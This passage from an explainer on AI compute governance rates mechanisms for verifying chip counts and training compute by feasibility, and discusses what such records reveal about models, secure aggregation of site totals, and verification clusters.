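Ansari rates the feasibility of these mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes, and "near-term" mechanisms could be built without fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" mechanisms have no clear path to a prototype.

| Mechanism | What it would help to establish | Rating |
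|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Chips at a site | Currently deployable |
| Cloud billing records | Chips and hours per customer | Currently deployable |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Accounts that belong together | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Chips in existence, completeness of the list | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | Whether listed chips are where they should be | Near-term |
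| Bandwidth limits outside the chips | Upper limit on the group | Near-term |
| Secure operation counters on chips | Work done by each chip | Requires R&D |
| Snapshots and training transcripts | Chips in a run, total compute | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG receipts | Chips in a run, total compute | Requires R&D |
| Bandwidth limits built into chips, such as the fixed set | Upper limit on the group | Speculative |

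An inspector can count chips and read billing records today, but the technical means of linking chips to a particular run still need research. Cooperative operators can already provide that link from their own switch records and job lists. For domestic regulation of such companies, Ansari suggests starting with the operation counters that H100s already have. International agreements would need counters that are secure against the chips' owner. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

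### What the records disclose

Developers have a commercial reason to prefer those of these methods that disclose less about their models. A chip's byte log can reveal the model's size and the number of training steps, which companies often keep secret. Logs of which chips exchange data would also show how the developer divided the model among them.

A compute total reveals much less about the model. A run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP could have trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens or a 140-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion. Scaling up one chip's operations discloses the number of chips but not the size of the model, whereas adding up bytes requires the gradient payload, which reveals the model's size.

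Several sites can report a total without revealing their individual figures. Suppose three sites performed 3, 5 and 8 units of compute. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one site adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If the sites' net adjustments are +7, −4 and −3, they report 10, 1 and 5. The sum is still 16, but the regulator can't work out the original figures. Masking is useful only if the regulator trusts the counters, because it doesn't make the figures true.

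Checking a declared training run in detail takes much more information. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a cluster that both sides have secured. The developer can supply models, data and code, but only a short result, such as whether the run complied, can leave the cluster. They consider declaring how many chips a company owns far less sensitive than declaring how it uses them, because competitors can't do much with the number of chips but could benefit directly from the model weights and algorithms.
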